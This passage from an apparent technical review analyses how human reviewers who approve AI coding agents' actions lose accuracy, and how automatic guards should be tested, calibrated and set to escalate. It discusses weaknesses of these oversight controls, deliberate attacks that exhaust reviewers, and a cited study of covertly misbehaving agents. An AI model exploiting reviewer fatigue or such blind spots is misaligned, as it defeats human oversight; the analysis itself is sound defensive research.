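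For a fall from 17% to 5%, the numerator is about 1.52 and the denominator is 0.12² = 0.0144, so n is 106 planted actions in each period, or 212 in total for one reviewer. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day, one of them planted, would need 212 working days, and by then the agent, the prompts and the reviewer's habits would all have changed. Bigger changes need fewer planted actions; detecting a fall from 60% to 30% takes 42 in each period.

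Planting tests more often would speed this up, but the measured catch rate would probably be higher than the reviewer's rate without tests, because people miss more dangers when dangers are rare. If one real prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and the software makes one in 100 a test, the reviewer sees about eleven dangerous-looking prompts in 1,000. Even one test for every real danger doubles how often danger appears. By the previous section's signal-detection arithmetic, a reviewer who came to expect danger twice as often could go from catching 5% to catching 17%.

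How much planted commands change a reviewer's expectation of danger depends on feedback. A reviewer who is told about every miss will soon think dangerous commands are more common, while one who approves a planted command and hears nothing has no reason to. Silent tests therefore disturb the measurement less, though tests with feedback may help the reviewer more. A team that tests with feedback should treat the measured catch rate as valid only while the testing continues.

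Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. If every planted command deletes an entire disk, people can score well by watching only for that. Anyone whose job depends on the score can raise it by refusing more commands of every kind, which is a good reason to publish the false-alarm rate beside it. Mitchell and colleagues favour planted errors, and suggest that a reviewer who misses one might be given a break, different duties or retraining. They also warn that planting errors is workplace surveillance, that an employer could use it to judge staff, and that reviewers may start aiming for a good score rather than accurate review.

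### Sharing data across reviewers

A team can measure its average decline in accuracy much faster than one reviewer can measure their own. If 106 reviewers each judge one planted action early in a session and another late in it, together they supply the 212 answers. This would also fix a weakness in Anthropic's comparison, since the same people would appear in both periods. But it gives only the group's average decline, and a guard that adjusts to each reviewer needs a measurement for each person.

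Partial pooling is a compromise between the group's figure and the individual's. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, describe a version of the Dawid–Skene model that pulls each person's estimated error rates towards the group average, which helps most when there are few answers from each person. For planted actions, a simple form is

estimated catch rate = (tests caught + k × team average) / (tests taken + k)

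The number k sets how much weight the team average gets and is estimated from the data. It is large when reviewers' true catch rates are similar. Suppose the team average is 14% and k is 10, which means true catch rates typically lie about ten percentage points from the average. A reviewer who catches two of five tests gets an estimate of 23%, well below her raw 40%. If she catches twenty of fifty, her estimate rises to 36%, because the larger sample outweighs the average. The same method can estimate decline by pulling each reviewer's early-to-late change towards the team's.

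The formula assumes that reviewers are variations on a common type. That assumption fails if Anthropic's testers were of the two kinds imagined earlier, with one in seven refusing every dangerous command and the rest refusing none. The formula would then estimate 43% for someone who had caught five out of five, whose true rate is 100%, and 9% for someone who had caught none, whose true rate is zero. A model with two types of reviewer would tell them apart after a test or two. The team should therefore look at the spread of raw results before choosing a formula. It should also avoid pooling people who do different jobs, because a security officer's estimate shouldn't depend on how often developers click "allow".

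### Signs that need no test

Planted actions are slow and intrusive, but the software already records data that may show signs of a reviewer's decline. Mitchell and colleagues list several. Review time may fall while the approval rate stays the same, or fail to rise when the agent does something more complicated. Reviewers may also disagree with the agent less over time, or stop asking for more information when the stakes go up. Measuring these signs doesn't require an answer key, but the paper proposes them without testing them on people who approve agent actions.

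A study of text labelling gives reason to doubt speed, the most obvious sign of a reviewer's accuracy. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana over more than two months. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, and agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the last. But the students sped up most between the first two batches, while agreement held steady, and agreement dropped most sharply after their speed had levelled off. Individual tweets that were labelled faster didn't show more disagreement either. The English mammogram readers in the previous section also sped up without getting worse.

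Agreement was more closely related to how far apart in time the students labelled the same tweet. Tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another had a kappa of 0.98, compared with 0.65 for those labelled more than a day apart. The researchers suspect that coursework deadlines spread the later batches over more days. Nobody measured accuracy, so the fall in agreement doesn't prove that the labels got worse.

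Two of the three students also gave the same label in longer and longer runs, which Abdulmumin and colleagues read as a sign of working on autopilot. This measure works poorly for approval prompts. A user who refuses 3% of prompts at random averages about 32 approvals per refusal, so long runs are normal even for someone who reads every word. Run length mostly reflects the approval rate, which can rise for reasons unrelated to attention.

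A few signs are stronger. A reviewer who approves a forty-word command a third of a second after it appears can't have read it. Counting approvals that are too fast for anyone to have read the text gives a minimum for the share of unread prompts, since some slower approvals may be unread too. For other signs, planted actions can test whether they predict accuracy. If reviewers catch fewer planted commands when they decide within two seconds than when they take ten, review time can help estimate their accuracy in the long gaps between tests. The team would have to check this for its own prompts and reviewers, and again after changing the prompt, because a clearer design could make two seconds long enough.

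## Which human judgements should a guard be fitted to and tested against?

Suppose that 2% of an agent's actions are dangerous. The reviewer rejects 13.6% of these, the catch rate in Anthropic's test, and 3% of the harmless ones, which is an assumed figure. Over 10,000 actions, the reviewer's answers would look like this:

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (200) | 27 | 173 |
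| Harmless (9,800) | 294 | 9,506 |

A guard that allows everything agrees with this reviewer more often than a perfect guard does. It matches the reviewer on every approval, which is 96.8% of the actions. A perfect guard stops the 200 dangerous actions and allows the rest, so it matches the reviewer on the 27 dangerous actions the reviewer blocked and the 9,506 safe actions the reviewer approved, or 95.3% of the actions.

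The whole gap between the two guards comes from the dangerous actions, where the guard that stops them matches the reviewer 27 times and the guard that allows them matches 173 times. The reviewer's false alarms don't contribute, because both guards allow every harmless action and so disagree with the same 294 rejections. The useless guard matches the reviewer more often whenever the reviewer catches fewer than half of the dangerous actions, however rare those actions are.

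Kappa ranks the perfect guard only slightly above the useless one, at 0.08 compared with 0. On both measures, a guard that copies the reviewer exactly, including the 173 misses, scores highest.

In Anthropic's test, the company's automatic check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers approved 86% of them. A guard that allowed all of these commands would have agreed with the testers 86% of the time. Anthropic's check agreed with them only about 22% of the time, assuming its decisions were unrelated to theirs. Tuning a guard to match a team's approval log could therefore raise the guard's agreement score while making it worse at stopping dangerous commands.

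### Learning from the approval log

Turan nevertheless suggests using the log as a training signal. The guard he proposes would adjust its thresholds based on what the reviewer always approves or always blocks. A model would also propose new rules based on the dangerous actions that got through, and those rules would have to pass a test before release.

The first part fits badly with Turan's own simulation, in which an overloaded reviewer approves actions that a fresh one would have stopped, because the log would record those approvals too. The second part needs information that the log doesn't contain, since a missed danger appears there as an ordinary approval.

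An approval should count for little in the opening example, where an action starts with a 2% chance of being dangerous. A rejection raises that chance to 8.5%, but an approval lowers it only to 1.8%. Five independent approvals of the same command lower it only to 1.1%, whereas a single approval from someone who catches 90% of dangers would lower it to 0.2%. If the developer approves the command five times without reading it, the approvals aren't independent and may provide almost no evidence that the command is safe.

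Some systems already learn from approvals. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that updates a statistical model after each decision by the developer. The model uses 13 features of a proposed action, including its size, its security sensitivity and the developer's earlier answers to similar actions. Actions that score above 0.90 run silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 run but appear in a summary, and those below 0.20 need the developer's approval. Five approvals on a utility file make later prompts about that file less likely, while three denials on an interface file make prompts about it more likely.

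Hedwig also treats an approval rate of at least 90% as a sign that a developer wants fewer prompts. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, so the average user would meet that threshold whether or not they read the prompts. Shukla and colleagues suggest giving recent decisions more weight so the agent can follow changing preferences. That seems sensible over weeks, but within a session it would give the most weight to decisions made when reviewers probably catch the fewest problems.

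Hedwig has some protection against this. Developers can set hard limits that approvals don't loosen, and they can withdraw trust from one type of action without resetting it for the others. But Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig only on simulated developers who had fixed preferences and never approved anything through inattention, so the test can't show what it would learn from people who do.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a better target: people's own decisions about data sharing. The study asked roughly 200 people whether an assistant should share particular items of personal data in imagined tasks. They could answer "always" or "never", or decide for that occasion only. A model that used a person's past answers and those of similar people correctly predicted 85.1% of the "always" and "never" answers. Always predicting "share"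 would have scored 69%, and the model scored only 67% without the person's past answers. Its accuracy rose to 94.4% when it was limited to its most confident predictions, which covered about a quarter of the requests.

These participants were choosing standing rules and had no other work to finish. The researchers had asked them about privacy beforehand and warned them that the assistant might request unnecessary data. People have the right to decide who sees their own data, so whether an answer is correct depends largely on their preference. But they could be wrong about what a task required. When they believed that an unnecessary item was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time, and a model that learned to repeat those answers would count as accurate.

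Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, which matters for any system that learns from past decisions. In their survey, 34% of practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 21% said they approved by default. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said he wasn't going to read anything. Rejections are ambiguous too, because a developer who refuses a command may object to that one action or to the agent's whole approach.

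A guard could still learn from the log by estimating how often people reject each kind of action, instead of copying the usual answer. If every dangerous command had a 13.6% chance of rejection and every harmless one a 3% chance, a guard trained on a large enough log could use an 8% cut-off to separate them almost perfectly. But like Dawid and Skene's model, the guard would treat a dangerous command as harmless if everyone approved it.

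### Majorities and distributions

A team could instead have several people label each action and take the majority answer, which assumes that most of them usually get it right. If three independent reviewers each catch 13.6% of dangerous actions, a majority vote catches only 5%, fewer than a single reviewer would. Treating an action as dangerous if any of the three rejects it raises the catch rate to 35.5%, but also raises the false-alarm rate from 3% to 8.7%.

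A guard can also be fitted to the whole distribution of labels. If seven out of ten reviewers reject a recursive deletion, its training target is 0.7 instead of "dangerous", so it can distinguish a contested action from one that everybody rejects. This requires many labels per action and assumes that they reflect considered opinions. The share of reviewers who reject an action also differs from its probability of harm. Seven out of ten might reject an action with a 5% chance of catastrophe, so the share can't be used as p in the first section's cost formula.

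Ordinary calibration measures penalise a guard for learning these shares. Suppose reviewers split seven to three in favour of rejecting each of 100 commands, and the guard scores every command 0.7. The majority label is "dangerous" for all 100, so the expected calibration error is the gap between the predicted 70% and the observed 100%, or 0.30. The guard could remove that error only by scoring every command 1.0, as if the reviewers had all agreed.

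*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the problem on pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hypothetical classifier that reproduced the human split exactly had a calibration error of 0.25, while RoBERTa, an ordinary language model, had 0.14. A standard adjustment cut RoBERTa's error to 0.03, but its average distance from the human split fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

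Baan and colleagues propose measuring that distance for each item. With two labels, it is the gap between the guard's score and the share of reviewers who reject the action. They acknowledge that it is hard to separate real disagreement from careless labelling. This is a serious limitation for approval prompts, because a guard that perfectly predicted the answers of inattentive reviewers would also get a perfect score on this measure.

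### Early and late answers

If a team has estimated how a reviewer's accuracy changes during a session, it can weight each answer by the reviewer's probable accuracy at the time. The calculation is the same as for the single approval above. The next table starts from a 2% chance of danger and uses the early and late catch rates from Anthropic's test. The false-alarm rates are assumptions.

| Reviewer at that moment | Chance of danger after a rejection | Chance of danger after an approval |
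|---|---|---|
| Early: rejects 17% of dangerous and 3% of harmless actions | 10% | 1.7% |
| Late: rejects 5% and 3% | 3% | 2.0% |
| Late: rejects 5% and 0.5% | 17% | 1.9% |

Late approvals should count for less than early ones, though approvals carry little information at any stage. A late rejection could be much weaker evidence than an early one if the reviewer has become worse at recognising danger, or considerably stronger if she has only become more tolerant. A reviewer who now rejects almost nothing probably has a good reason when she does. A team therefore needs to know the false-alarm rate as well as the catch rate before it can weight rejections.

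Weighting also assumes that the estimated rates apply to the action being reviewed. A reviewer might catch half of the attempts to publish a secret key but almost no misleading build commands. A single average catch rate would give her approvals the same weight in both cases.

### Relabelling a sample

A team can also give a sample of logged actions to new reviewers, with more time and evidence than the people who answered the original prompts had. For `rm -rf build`, the evidence might include a list of the files in the directory and whether version control could restore them.

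The labels will be better only if the reviewers can find out what the command would do. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed most of the silent defects even though they could run the code. Relabelling also can't recover what the user wanted, so the developer who set the task should say what that was, preferably when she isn't in the middle of other work.

A random sample is inefficient when dangerous actions are rare, since 1,000 actions would include only about 20 dangerous ones. The team can sample more heavily from actions that the guard scored high or on which the guard and the original reviewer disagreed. It must then weight each action by the inverse of its chance of selection when calculating error rates, or dangerous actions will appear far more common than they are. Including a higher share of dangerous actions may also help the reviewers, since radiologists missed fewer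 cancers when half the cases contained one. The sample must still include some actions that the guard allowed and the reviewer approved, because any dangerous actions that both missed will be among them.

### Correcting for mistakes in the reference labels

Even fairly accurate reference labels can distort a guard's score. Suppose a guard escalates 1,000 of the 10,000 actions, including 160 of the 200 dangerous ones, so its true catch rate is 80%. Fresh reviewers then relabel every action, rejecting 80% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the harmless ones. They reject about 145 of the escalated actions and 211 of the allowed ones. Scored against these labels, the guard would appear to have caught only 145 of 356 dangerous actions, or 41%.

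Most of the 211 rejections are false alarms. There are so many harmless actions that the 2% rejected by mistake outnumber all the real dangers the guard missed.

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the reference reviewers have a catch rate c and a false-alarm rate f, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is

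true share dangerous = (share rejected − f) / (c − f)

The numerator subtracts the false-alarm rate, and the denominator scales up the remainder to account for dangerous actions the reviewers missed. The reviewers rejected 2.35% of the 9,000 allowed actions, so the estimated share that was dangerous is (2.35% − 2%) / 78%, or about 0.44%, which is 40 actions. The same calculation gives 160 for the escalated group, so the corrected catch rate is 160 out of 200, or 80%.

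The correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the team believed that f was 2.2% instead of 2%, the same labels would give a catch rate of 90%. Small samples are also a problem, because dividing by c − f magnifies sampling error. For the reviewer in the opening example, c − f is only 0.106, so the error grows more than ninefold. The correction can't make labels reliable if the reviewer barely distinguishes dangerous actions from harmless ones.

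The formula also assumes that reviewers are equally good at spotting the dangerous actions the guard caught and the ones it missed. This is doubtful, because an action that looks routine to the guard probably looks routine to people. If reviewers spotted only half the dangerous actions that the guard missed, the corrected catch rate would be 87% instead of the true 80%. The test actions planted to estimate c should therefore include dangerous actions that the guard tends to miss.

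### Choosing whose judgement counts

Better labelling won't settle a disagreement between people who have different amounts to lose. A distribution of labels shows how many people object to an action, but not who they are. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes the choice of whose judgements to use an explicit part of the design.

Their system learns to predict how each individual annotator would label a new case. Its designer specifies a jury by giving seats to people with particular characteristics. The system draws jurors who fit the description, predicts each one's answer and combines the answers. It repeats this with different jurors to measure how much the result depends on who was drawn. It can also find the smallest change in the jury's membership that would reverse a decision.

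Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries to judge whether comments were toxic. The juries changed 14% of the classifications. The system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a model trained on combined labels.

An agent guard's jury could depend on the action. A developer might have every seat when the agent wants to delete files in her own project, while the people whose records are at stake might have most of the seats when it wants to change a shared database. This keeps the largest group of annotators from setting the standard for everyone by default. But the system would learn each juror's lapses along with their values. If a security officer labelled the last hundred actions without reading them, her simulated vote would be more lenient than her real opinion, so jury learning needs careful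 labels as much as a majority vote does.

A written policy doesn't depend on anyone paying attention when a prompt appears. For example, whoever would bear the loss might decide that an agent may delete files only if version control can restore them. But people can't always say in advance what they want. As Salerno and colleagues note, when Yan's participants could set standing rules, they chose "ask" for most of them, so they still had to decide at the prompt. Those rules also blocked less overreach than either approving each action individually or using an automatic review.

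How a policy is enforced also matters, because a rule that software enforces directly doesn't rely on the agent to follow it. In the Hedwig evaluation, Shukla and colleagues gave Claude Code written instructions to ask before certain changes. A language model judged that four operations required a question, and Claude Code asked about two. It failed to ask about two changes that the instructions specifically covered. This was a single run, so it is little evidence of how often that happens.

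Policy and relabelling work best together. The people who bear the risk can define what counts as dangerous, and fresh reviewers can apply that definition to a sample. Lunghi's two engineers shared a definition of security but still disagreed on a third of programs, so the policy needs examples as well as a definition. The resulting labels test the guard better than the approval log does, though the log is still useful for finding prompts that people consider unnecessary.

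### What a guarantee of human agreement guarantees

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) offers a formal guarantee that an automatic judge will agree with people. The judges are language models that choose the better of two texts. A model answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise passes the case to a stronger model. If no model is confident enough, the case gets no answer. A guard could similarly decide clear cases and send the rest to a person.

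The user chooses an acceptable rate of disagreement, α, and a small probability, δ, that the guarantee will fail. The method promises that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(judge agrees with human, given that the judge answers) ≥ 1 − α

The method chooses the threshold using a calibration set of cases labelled by people. It starts with a very strict threshold and counts how often the judge's confident answers differ from the human labels. It then calculates an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement, allowing for chance. If the bound is at most α, it tries a slightly looser threshold; otherwise it stops. With α and δ both at 10%, five disagreements in 100 confident answers would pass and six would not.

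In 1,000 trials on summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement, the method met the target 90.8% of the time and answered 55.7% of cases. Where several people had labelled a case, agreement meant matching the majority. Jung and colleagues also found that, in a set of chatbot conversations, people disagreed with one another more often on the cases the method declined to answer. This is encouraging for a guard, because those are the cases that most need a person.

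But the guarantee covers only agreement with the human labels, so it is useful only if those labels are worth matching. Suppose a team in the opening example required 95% agreement with the reviewer and tested each guard on 1,000 logged decisions. The guard that allows everything would usually pass and the perfect guard would usually fail, even though Jung's mathematics would be correct in both cases.

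It also assumes that the calibration cases and the new ones are independent draws from the same distribution. Related methods, called conformal prediction, usually need the slightly weaker condition of exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the cases wouldn't change their joint probability. A reviewer who drifts breaks both conditions, because they are more likely to reject a command at the tenth prompt than the same command at the ninetieth. Calibration labels from the start of sessions are then weak evidence about agreement at the end.

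Sampling labels from whole sessions helps only partly. If future sessions have the same length and the same pattern of decline, the guarantee can hold for a prompt drawn at random from all of them, but it still doesn't hold separately for late prompts. The new threshold also changes how many prompts the reviewer sees. That may change the reviewer's answers, in which case the labels used for calibration would no longer match them once the guard is in use.

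Jung and colleagues calibrated their method on texts from one group of chatbots and tested it on texts from another, and it still met its targets more than 90% of the time. The test changed the texts but not the way people judged them, so we can't infer from it what happens when reviewers' judgements change over time.

Some conformal methods relax these assumptions. *Conformal Prediction under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz et al., 2023) uses the spread of expert opinions about each case instead of a single label, which deals with disagreement but not with drift. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) makes the method more cautious after each error and slightly less cautious after each success. Over a long run, this keeps the error rate close to its target even if the data keep changing.

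That adjustment would be dangerous for an agent guard if the reviewer's latest click determined what counted as an error. As the reviewer approved more actions, more of the guard's decisions to block would count as errors, and the guard would learn to allow more too. The agreement rate could stay on target throughout. To keep the guard from drifting with the reviewer, the corrections would have to come from labels that don't drift with her, such as planted test actions or a relabelled sample.

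## How much should a guard escalate if each escalation wears the reviewer down?

A guard should escalate less often to a reviewer who catches less, and less often still if each escalation makes the reviewer less accurate on the next. In a simulation by Turan, the guard let the least danger through when it escalated about two-thirds of all actions rather than all of them. But that result depends on the order in which actions arrive and on a decline in reviewer accuracy that Turan assumed. Other researchers have built methods for tiring or overloaded reviewers, but have tested these methods almost entirely on simulated people.

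### Allow, ask or block

The first section's rule assumed a reviewer whose catch rate, r, never changes, and a catastrophe that costs as much as 50 prompts. If an action has a probability p of being catastrophic, asking beats allowing when

p > 1 / (50r).

That is 2% for a perfect reviewer, about 12% at the 17% catch rate Anthropic found early in sessions, and about 40% at the 5% catch rate it found late in sessions.

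The guard can also block the action without asking. This prevents every catastrophe but stops harmless work too, and then the agent has to find another way or the developer has to run the command by hand. Let b be the cost of blocking a harmless action, measured in prompts. Blocking costs b(1 − p) on average. Allowing costs 50p, and asking costs 1 + 50p(1 − r). So blocking beats allowing when

p > b / (50 + b)

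and beats asking when

p > (b − 1) / (b + 50(1 − r)).

If blocking a harmless action is as bad as ten prompts, the best choices are:

| Reviewer's catch rate | Allow if the risk is below | Ask if it is between | Block if it is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 2% and 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 4% | 4% and 26% | 26% |
| 17% | 12% | 12% and 17% | 17% |
| 5% | 17% | never | 17% |

If `rm -rf build` has a 15% risk of destroying something irreplaceable, the guard should ask the reviewer who catches 17% of harmful commands. With the reviewer who catches 5%, it should let the deletion run, because asking would almost never help and blocking would usually stop harmless work. At a 20% risk, it should block the command with either reviewer.

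Asking can be the best choice only if the catch rate exceeds 1/b + 1/50. That minimum is 12% when b = 10 and 22% when b = 5. Anthropic's testers caught less than 22% even early in a session. The choice therefore depends heavily on b, the loss from a block, which may often be small. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code's automatic check blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user directly. But Anthropic gives no figure for the work lost to blocks, so b remains a guess.

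These formulas also assume that the reviewer never refuses a harmless action. Each such refusal wastes work just as a mistaken block does, so a reviewer who makes them is worth asking even less often.

### What Turan's guard could decide alone

Turan looked for the escalation threshold with the lowest loss on his 125 test actions before he simulated a tiring reviewer. He scored the doubtful actions with two of Anthropic's language models, Haiku and the stronger Sonnet. Escalating everything gave the lowest loss with Haiku, while with Sonnet the guard could allow the few actions that scored below 10.

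This result follows from the penalties and the small number of harmless actions in the test set. A guard that allowed all 42 harmless actions would save 42 prompts. But the penalty for allowing one catastrophic action is 49 higher than for escalating it, so a single such mistake outweighs everything the guard could save. In ordinary use, where most actions are harmless, the same guard could gain far more by allowing some of them. Turan also assigns no penalty when the reviewer approves a catastrophic action, so this policy is best only if the reviewer is perfect.

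He also drew a risk–coverage curve, which assumes the guard allows actions in order from the lowest risk score to the highest. Coverage is the share of all actions allowed so far, and risk is the share of those allowed that are dangerous. Turan counts 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous, including those that only needed approval. The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. In single runs, Haiku scored 0.373 and Sonnet 0.351.

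Those numbers are better than they look. Once a guard has allowed the 42 harmless actions, only dangerous ones are left to allow, so even a perfect ranking gives an area of about 0.30. A random ranking gives about 0.66. Haiku's ranking is therefore roughly four-fifths of the way from random to perfect, and Sonnet's is slightly better.

A few dangerous actions received very low scores, so the guard could catch them all only by escalating nearly every harmless action too. An average such as the area under the curve hides this, so a team that cares about rare catastrophes should check the low-score end of the curve separately. Turan gives little weight to the difference between the two models, since disagreement over the labels could account for a gap of that size.

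### Turan's tiring reviewer

In the simulation, the reviewer's catch rate depends on ℓ, the number of prompts they have already handled:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of prompts up to which they catch every dangerous action. Each prompt beyond C lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at a load of 45 prompts and 20% at 65 or more.

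Turan tried a range of thresholds and counted the dangerous actions that got through because either the guard allowed them or the reviewer approved them. The first three result columns below are his. The last two come from applying his formula to the same mix of actions in a different order.

| Capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Everything escalated | Everything escalated, random order | Everything escalated, dangerous actions first |
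|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% | 61% | 52% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% | 52% | 37% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% | 36% | 14% |

For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, escalating everything lets 57% of the danger through, compared with 42% at the best escalation rate. Safety rises with the escalation rate and then falls, a pattern Turan calls an inverted U.

Even at the best rate, the reviewer wears out. With a capacity of 10, escalating 64% of the actions means 80 prompts, and by the fiftieth the reviewer has fallen to the floor of stopping only 20% of dangerous actions. Escalating likely dangers still helps, because the reviewer stops some that the guard would otherwise allow. The 20% floor is another number that Turan chose.

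### When does more escalation make things worse?

Turan acknowledges that the inverted U follows directly from the decline he assumed, but it also depends on which actions the guard escalates. In his model, escalating more actions at random would always stop more danger, because even the most tired reviewer catches some. Extra escalations do harm only when they involve safer actions than the guard was already escalating and use up attention the reviewer needs later for a dangerous one.

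The order of the actions therefore matters. If the reviewer sees all the dangerous actions first, the harmless prompts that follow can't do any harm, because no dangerous actions remain. As the last column shows, escalating everything in that order lets less danger through than Turan's best threshold does. His own figures for full escalation are also worse than a random order would give, so the dangerous actions must have come later than average in his list.

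Nobody could achieve that ideal order, since it requires knowing which actions are dangerous. A team that reviews requests from dozens of agents could come closer by sorting its queue by risk score, though agents with low-risk requests would have to wait. A developer with one agent can do little sorting, because the agent usually needs an answer about one command before it can propose the next.

Turan assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, but he warns that real ones make mistakes from the start. If we scale his curve down so that a fresh reviewer catches 17%, then with a capacity of 25, the best threshold stops about 10% of the danger and full escalation stops about 7%. The gap between them shrinks from 15 percentage points to less than three. The relative size of the decline he assumes isn't absurd, though. His reviewer ends at a fifth of the starting rate, while Anthropic's late testers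 caught a little under a third of what the early ones did.

Anthropic's figures can also replace the assumed curve. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, and an agent proposes 200 actions with the dangerous ones spread evenly among them. If the guard escalates all 200, the reviewer catches 8% of the dangerous actions. A guard that escalates only 50 does better if those 50 include more than 47% of the dangerous actions, which is not a demanding standard. But this calculation assumes that the gap between Anthropic's early and late testers reflects a decline within each person caused by the prompts, which the company's figures don't establish. Even if the 50 included every dangerous action, the reviewer would still approve 83% of them.

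The wear on the reviewer can go into the threshold too. On the sloping part of Turan's curve, each prompt lowers the catch rate for every later prompt by 0.02. Let D be the number of catastrophic actions the reviewer has still to meet on that slope. One more prompt then costs 1 for the interruption and 0.02 × 50 × D, or simply D, for the catastrophes that the reviewer will approve because of it. The guard should ask when

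p > (1 + D) / (50r).

For a fresh reviewer with ten catastrophic actions still to come, this raises the threshold from 2% to 22%. Turan's test set would include about ten such actions, because a quarter of its actions are catastrophic and the slope is 40 prompts long. If only one action in 1,000 were catastrophic, the same 40 prompts would include 0.04 on average, and the threshold would rise only to 2.08%.

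So where danger is rare, the main harm from a needless prompt is the interruption, at least if each outcome is as bad as assumed here. If a catastrophe were as bad as 5,000 prompts, wearing down the reviewer would do four times as much harm as the interruption, even with danger this rare. A team can't tell whether wear matters for its own threshold without estimating how often danger occurs and how bad it would be.

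A little outside evidence suggests that selective escalation can catch more bad behaviour than reviewing everything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison on agents that misbehaved covertly, in which escalating selected cases raised the share of bad behaviour detected by about 15% over reviewing everything, with false alarms held at 1%. This is only one comparison at one setting. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also has no measurements of reviewers' time or of the defects they missed, and presents the saving in attention as a design claim.

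Attackers can also overload reviewers deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks meant to exhaust reviewers. A guard that seldom asks about routine actions is harder to exploit in this way.

### FALCON and the cost of using up attention

Learning to defer can find such a policy from data instead of deriving it by hand. Earlier methods passed a case to a person whenever the model was unsure. Learning to defer also estimates how likely the person is to be right and, in its simplest form, passes the case on only if the person is more likely to be right than the model. If a guard is 70% sure about a command and the reviewer judges such commands correctly 60% of the time, an earlier method might ask the reviewer, but learning to defer would not.

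Turan takes the idea of a reviewer who tires with use from Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their system, FALCON, assumes that a person first warms up and then declines. With n for the number of cases the person has handled, accuracy during the warm-up is

w₀ + (w_peak − w₀) × (n / n_peak)²

and afterwards it is

w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp(k(n − n_mid))).

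Accuracy starts at w₀, reaches w_peak after n_peak cases, and then falls along an S-shaped curve towards w_base. It is halfway down at n_mid, and k sets how steep the fall is. With one of the paper's example settings, a person reviewing 200 images starts at 90% accuracy, reaches 100% after ten, falls to 85% by the 75th and ends near 70%.

FALCON uses the current image and n to decide whether to send the image to the person or let the model answer. n rises by one each time the person gets an image, so each decision affects how accurate the person will be on every later image. The system can therefore learn to keep the person fresh for harder images. It learns by trial and error over many simulated sessions, with a reward for each correct final answer.

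FALCON also has a penalty that grows when the share of cases sent to the person goes outside set limits. For example, to have the model handle about 40% of cases, Zhang and colleagues required it to send between 55% and 65% to the person. FALCON chooses which cases to send within those limits, but someone has to set them. To find the best escalation rate, a team would have to train the system at several rates and compare the results.

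Zhang and colleagues did make that comparison on images. When the simulated person tired normally or rapidly, splitting the work between the person and the model was more accurate than leaving it all to either one. When the person stayed accurate throughout, no split had an advantage. These results resemble Turan's inverted U, but the model in FALCON answers the cases it keeps, while Turan's guard allows them.

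The benchmark used everyday photographs, photographs labelled by emotion, and images of colon tissue and mouse bone. FALCON was between 0.9 and 3 percentage points more accurate than the best rival method on each set, averaged over all ways of dividing the work. On the everyday photographs, with every system trained for the particular pattern of fatigue, it led by 0.8 points when the person's accuracy barely declined, 3.8 when it declined normally and 5 when it declined fast. The benefit therefore seems to come from allowing for fatigue, although these simulated people tired in exactly the way FALCON was designed for.

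The simulated people also made unrealistically simple mistakes. One who was 80% accurate had a 20% chance of choosing a random wrong label, however easy or hard the image was. Zhang and colleagues did try one curve from real mammogram readers, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 films, and FALCON still outperformed the other methods. But they applied the curve to simulated answers about colon tissue, and the much larger English screening trial found no such fall, though its batches were shorter.

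FALCON's reward would have to change before it could control an agent guard. The reward counts every error equally, so it favours allowing everything when danger is rare. FALCON also cannot detect that a particular reviewer's accuracy is falling faster than expected, because it counts the cases they have handled without checking their answers. In its model, reviewers do not recover until the next session. A developer who sees five prompts an hour may well recover between them, so fifty prompts spread over a day could do less harm than FALCON's count implies.

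### Sharing cases among several reviewers

When one reviewer is overloaded, a team can also ask someone else. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a method for dividing cases among people who make different mistakes and can each handle a limited number. Turan took from it the idea that deferral should account for both the unequal severity of errors and reviewers' limited capacity.

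One model estimates the right answer to each case. A second estimates how likely each person is to judge that case correctly. It needs only one person's decision on each past case, so it suits teams where nobody checks a colleague's work. A solver then assigns a whole batch at once to minimize the expected cost of errors while keeping everyone within their limit.

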